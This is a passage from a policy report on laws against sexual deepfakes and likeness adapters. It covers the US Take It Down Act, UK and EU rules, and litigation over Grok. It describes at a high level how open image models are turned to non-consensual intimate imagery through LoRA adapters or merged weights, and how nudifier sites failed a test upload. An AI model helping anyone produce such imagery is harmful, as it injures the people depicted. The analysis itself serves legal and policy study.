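Unlike a hub's terms or a developer's safeguards, laws can impose prison sentences and fine companies that ignore complaints. But most laws on sexual fakes apply to images, and a likeness adapter contains no image.

Lawmakers can prohibit publishing a sexual fake, making one, supplying a tool for making them, or using someone's likeness without permission. Laws against publishing or making these fakes can punish a person who misuses an adapter, usually after the harm is done. Only laws on tools or likenesses could make sharing the adapter itself illegal, and it is unclear how far current laws do so.

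### Publishing a fake in the United States

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers genuine photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made intimate images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from genuine ones. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher harmed that adult or meant to, that they hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years for a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a minor. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months.

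A man who makes fakes of a colleague and keeps them to himself commits no offence under this Act. Fakes of adult performers, who were common subjects of adapters on Civitai, may also be hard to prosecute, because a defendant could argue that the performer had already exposed her body commercially. The Act better protects someone who agreed to an adapter for limited purposes, because consenting to the creation of an image doesn't count as consenting to its publication.

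The Act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. The person depicted, or someone she authorises, has to sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that she didn't consent, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

This duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and to any that regularly publish NCII. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites that choose their own content. Civitai almost certainly qualifies, because it consists largely of pictures and models uploaded by users. Hugging Face probably does too, though it could argue that it mainly hosts software rather than providing a forum.

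### Does the removal duty cover an adapter?

The Act requires a covered platform to remove only an "intimate visual depiction", and never mentions models or software. It takes the definition of that phrase from a 2022 statute, which relies on the definition of a visual depiction in federal child-pornography law. That definition includes stored data that someone can convert into an image, so a lawyer could argue that it includes adapters.

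The argument seems weak. A photograph's file always converts into the same photograph, but an adapter does nothing without a base model and a prompt. The same adapter can produce a headshot or a nude, so it is hard to say that the file depicts anyone's intimate parts. On the most natural reading, a woman who finds an adapter that reproduces her likeness can have the nude previews on its page removed within 48 hours, but not the adapter itself.

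Anyone who has the file can also replace the pictures the platform removes. At four seconds a picture, one gaming graphics card could generate about 43,000 new ones in 48 hours. None would be an identical copy of the removed picture, so each one published would need a new removal request.

After a conviction, the court must order the offender to forfeit property used to commit the crime, which could include the computer that holds the base model and the adapter. Forfeiture doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded.

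The Act may have had its largest effect on adapters so far indirectly, through Civitai, which cited it when banning all likenesses of real people. The Act doesn't require such a broad ban.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited people to report platforms that hadn't removed an image or responded within 48 hours. These steps may make platforms answer requests faster, but they aren't evidence that people make fewer fakes. The forum study found no significant fall in activity after the House passed the bill, but its data end eight months before the removal duty began, so it didn't test the duty's effect.

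### Making a fake

Several countries also punish people who create a sexual fake, even if they never publish it. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares these laws. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone in England and Wales who deliberately makes or requests an intimate image of a woman commits an offence unless she consents or they reasonably believe she does. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a motive. Scotland's government has consulted on similar offences.

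| Jurisdiction | What the law punishes | Maximum sentence or court |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creating or soliciting | Magistrates' courts only |
| South Korea | Creating | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
| Australia, federal law | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the material |
| Victoria, Australia | Producing or distributing | 3 years |

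A law that makes it an offence to create fakes covers a man who makes them of a colleague and keeps them on his own computer. It applies whether he uses an adapter or an editing model, whereas he could avoid most technical controls by switching tools.

The offence of soliciting could cover many of the requests on 4chan, where users ask strangers to digitally undress women they know. It applies less clearly to requests for adapters. A Civitai user who posted red-carpet photographs and asked for a LoRA adapter was requesting a file, not necessarily an intimate image. If he then used the file to make an intimate image, he would commit the offence of creating it, but the adapter's maker might not have committed any offence.

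These laws are hard to enforce against people who make fakes at home. A victim can't report a picture she doesn't know about, and police have little reason to search the computer of someone nobody has reported. If police have seized a computer for another reason, an adapter trained on the victim's photographs could still help prove in court that its owner made the fakes and didn't just download them.

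Bailie compares the offences, not their effects. South Korea has some of the most comprehensive rules, but its long maximum prison sentence doesn't show that fewer people make fakes there.

### Supplying a tool in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has also created offences for people who make or supply nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on these offences, which are in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Police in England and Wales can therefore investigate the people who made or supplied a tool, as well as the person who used it to make a particular picture.

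The clearest target is a commercial nudifier site. A likeness adapter is harder to classify because it generates nothing on its own, and with a base model it can generate both ordinary and intimate images. A court would have to decide whether an adapter is a "generator", and whether the answer depends on its purpose. An adapter whose filename advertises pornography of a named actress would be a much easier case than one labelled only with her name, even if the two files work identically.

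### The European Union's ban

The European Union has made the broadest attempt to ban the tools, through an amendment to its AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The ban has applied since 2 December.

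A new article in the AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

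Read literally, this would prohibit almost any capable image generator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows it in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to make such material. A system for consensual sexual images is still allowed, but its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.
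- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and checking outputs. Providers must also respond when they see misuse or receive reports of it.

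A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. However, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply to people whose use of AI is purely personal and non-professional. If that exemption also limits the new ban, someone who makes fakes of an acquaintance for personal use may face only national criminal law.

### What the ban means for open weights and adapters

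The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't permit prohibited practices, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* points out. Developers of open-weight models do get some allowance for being unable to change copies people have already downloaded. When users get around the safeguards, the developer's response must be reasonable given its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases".

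Before release, developers have to consider foreseeable ways of defeating their safeguards "without significant technical modification". How strict the ban is for open models may depend on whether adding a LoRA counts as such a modification. If it does, a developer could comply by showing that its unmodified model resists requests for NCII. Cinder's test of the FLUX.2 models on 3,800 prompts would then be relevant evidence. If it doesn't, developers would need weights that resist fine-tuning, which researchers don't yet know how to make reliably.

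Both readings can be argued. Training an adapter changes what the model can do, which seems significant, but loading one that somebody else trained takes a few clicks. A court might also treat training and loading differently.

Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This would most clearly cover a person who merges sexual content into a base model and publishes the merged model.

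The ban may not cover a likeness adapter published by itself as a downloadable file. It applies to AI systems, and the 2024 Act says that even a complete model is not a system until someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. An adapter is only an addition to a model. A website that runs the adapter for its visitors, however, looks like a system.

The position of hubs is also uncertain. The recital describes the duties of providers and users, and a hub that only stores other people's files may be neither. Hugging Face would find that harder to argue about Spaces, since it supplies the computing power that runs them. *Targeted and Ignored*, an October 2026 policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues for the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, recommended that the new rules also cover "the misuse of open-weight models". This suggests that the think tank's researchers didn't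 expect the ban to deal fully with open models.

Some of these questions may become clearer soon. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### The first days of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Even if every EU country blocked the sites perfectly, about five-sixths of this traffic could continue unless the operators shut down.

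Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main response to the law seemed to be asking users to tick a box saying they had consent.

Austria's Green party, which was campaigning for immediate enforcement, said in a press release that none of the sites had effective safeguards (Grüne, 2026). That is probably true, but the test can't quite prove it. The ban protects identifiable people, and the person in the test picture didn't exist, so a site could claim that it would have recognised and refused a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or create a legal way to test them with photographs that real people have donated.

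At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If regulators closed those sites, other operators could set up new ones with the same weights.

One day is far too short to judge the ban, and not all of its enforcers were ready. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. Germany has assigned this work to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which Köver says received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old, and Austria hadn't named an authority, according to the Greens.

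The Commission began by using its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifier apps off their services. App stores and search engines are a sensible place to start for tools aimed at casual users, but controls there will matter less to people who already know where to download a base model and an adapter.

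### Rights in a person's likeness

A law on likenesses could avoid the question of whether an adapter is an image or an AI system. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would give people a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The 2025 text also covered products designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person. That description closely fits a likeness adapter, and the bill would apply whether or not the pictures were sexual.

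Denmark's government proposed a narrower approach in 2025. It would amend copyright law to let people object when others share realistic imitations of their face, voice or body, with exceptions for satire and parody. The amendment would cover pictures made with an adapter, but it would cover the adapter itself only if a court treated the file as an imitation.

Rights of this kind are most useful to celebrities, who can pay a lawyer to find and sue an uploader. A student whose classmate has made an adapter of her may not know it exists. These rights also put lawful uses at greater risk than rules limited to intimate images do, because a satirist's adapter of a head of government is also a product designed to imitate one identified person.

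### Cases against people and companies

Much of the recent litigation over AI-made sexual images concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot. Techdirt, a technology and law blog, reported in July 2026 that several people had sued xAI over images Grok made, and that police had arrested others for using it to make child sexual abuse material. Some of the arrests followed reports from the social network X to the American clearing house for such material. xAI has also sued one of its users.

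These cases depend on records that a hosted service keeps. X could report its users because their requests passed through its servers, but no service keeps a similar record when someone loads a likeness adapter at home. The person who uploaded the adapter is easier to trace because the hub has their account details. Uploaders may be the best target for a law that clearly covers the adapter file.

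Officials have pressed Hugging Face more about its hosted tools than about adapters, and neither Senator Hassan's letter nor Sarah El Haïry's referral required the company to remove anything.

### False notices and free expression

Critics of the Take It Down Act mainly fear that platforms will delete lawful material. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The concern comes from the platform's incentives. Suppose that *q* is the chance that a request is valid, *F* is the cost to the platform of wrongly keeping an image, and *V* is the cost of wrongly removing one. Removing the image is the cheaper choice whenever

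$$qF > (1-q)V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{V}{V+F}$$

If wrongly keeping an image costs a platform $1,000 and wrongly removing one costs it $1, the platform should remove any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. The Act raises the first cost through FTC penalties and lowers the second by protecting platforms that remove material in good faith. It requires a signature and a statement of good faith from the person who complains, but sets no penalty for lying. Someone could therefore file false requests to remove a performer's consensual work or an embarrassing news photograph.

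The Act has no penalty for people who knowingly send false removal requests, though Congress could add one without slowing down honest requests. The Act's existing limits don't justify that omission, and neither does the lesser harm of a mistaken removal. A platform can reject a request about a clothed picture without investigating consent, because the duty covers only intimate images. The protection for good-faith removals also depends on facts that make the violation apparent. A mistaken removal does less damage than leaving up a fake that thousands of people may copy, especially if the platform restores lawful pictures quickly.

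Laws on tools raise a different problem because the same software has lawful uses. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt strongly dislikes nudifier apps but argued in July 2026 that the law was far too broad and clearly violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law on likeness adapters would face a similar challenge in the United States if it also covered satire, consensual work or a person's adapter of their own face.

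The EU's ban does not cover clothed pictures, cartoonish depictions or consensual material. According to the law's recitals, these exclusions make the restriction on free expression proportionate. A picture of Putin in a clown suit would be lawful, but a realistic nude of him would seem to be prohibited even as political satire. The American offence, by contrast, excludes matters of public concern.

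### Small hosts and the record of voluntary rules

The Take It Down Act has no exemption for small platforms, and the FTC can also enforce it against non-profits. A volunteer who runs a small site for sharing models and pictures has the same 48 hours as Meta to remove a reported intimate image, including at weekends. The Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which may give the volunteer some protection, but that depends on how generously the FTC interprets the phrase.

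In Europe, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver's summary, it argued that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The requirement that safeguards be reasonable for the particular system partly addresses that objection, but it may leave small developers unsure how much testing they need to pay for.

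Supporters of stricter laws reply that the existing approach has left too much to victims and companies. Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. The 50 include members whose pages may never have contained a fake, and only eight, all women, still had manipulated sexual images online. Perhaps more worrying for prevention, pages about 22 members placed a link to a nudifier tool beside the member's biography or portrait.

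Shultz and colleagues criticize rules that apply only after the harm is done, depend on victims to report it, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites. They want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties too. Such laws would make the pressure that payment companies put on Civitai less arbitrary, if sites could appeal.

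Hugging Face left explicitly named adapters up for months despite its own consent rule, which also supports placing some legal duty on hubs. A modest law could extend the 48-hour process to model files. The person depicted would identify the adapter, and the hub would have to remove it and block exact copies by their hash, which even a small host could manage. A penalty for knowingly false requests and a right of appeal would protect people who share adapters lawfully. The process would still have the usual limits of complaints and hash matching.
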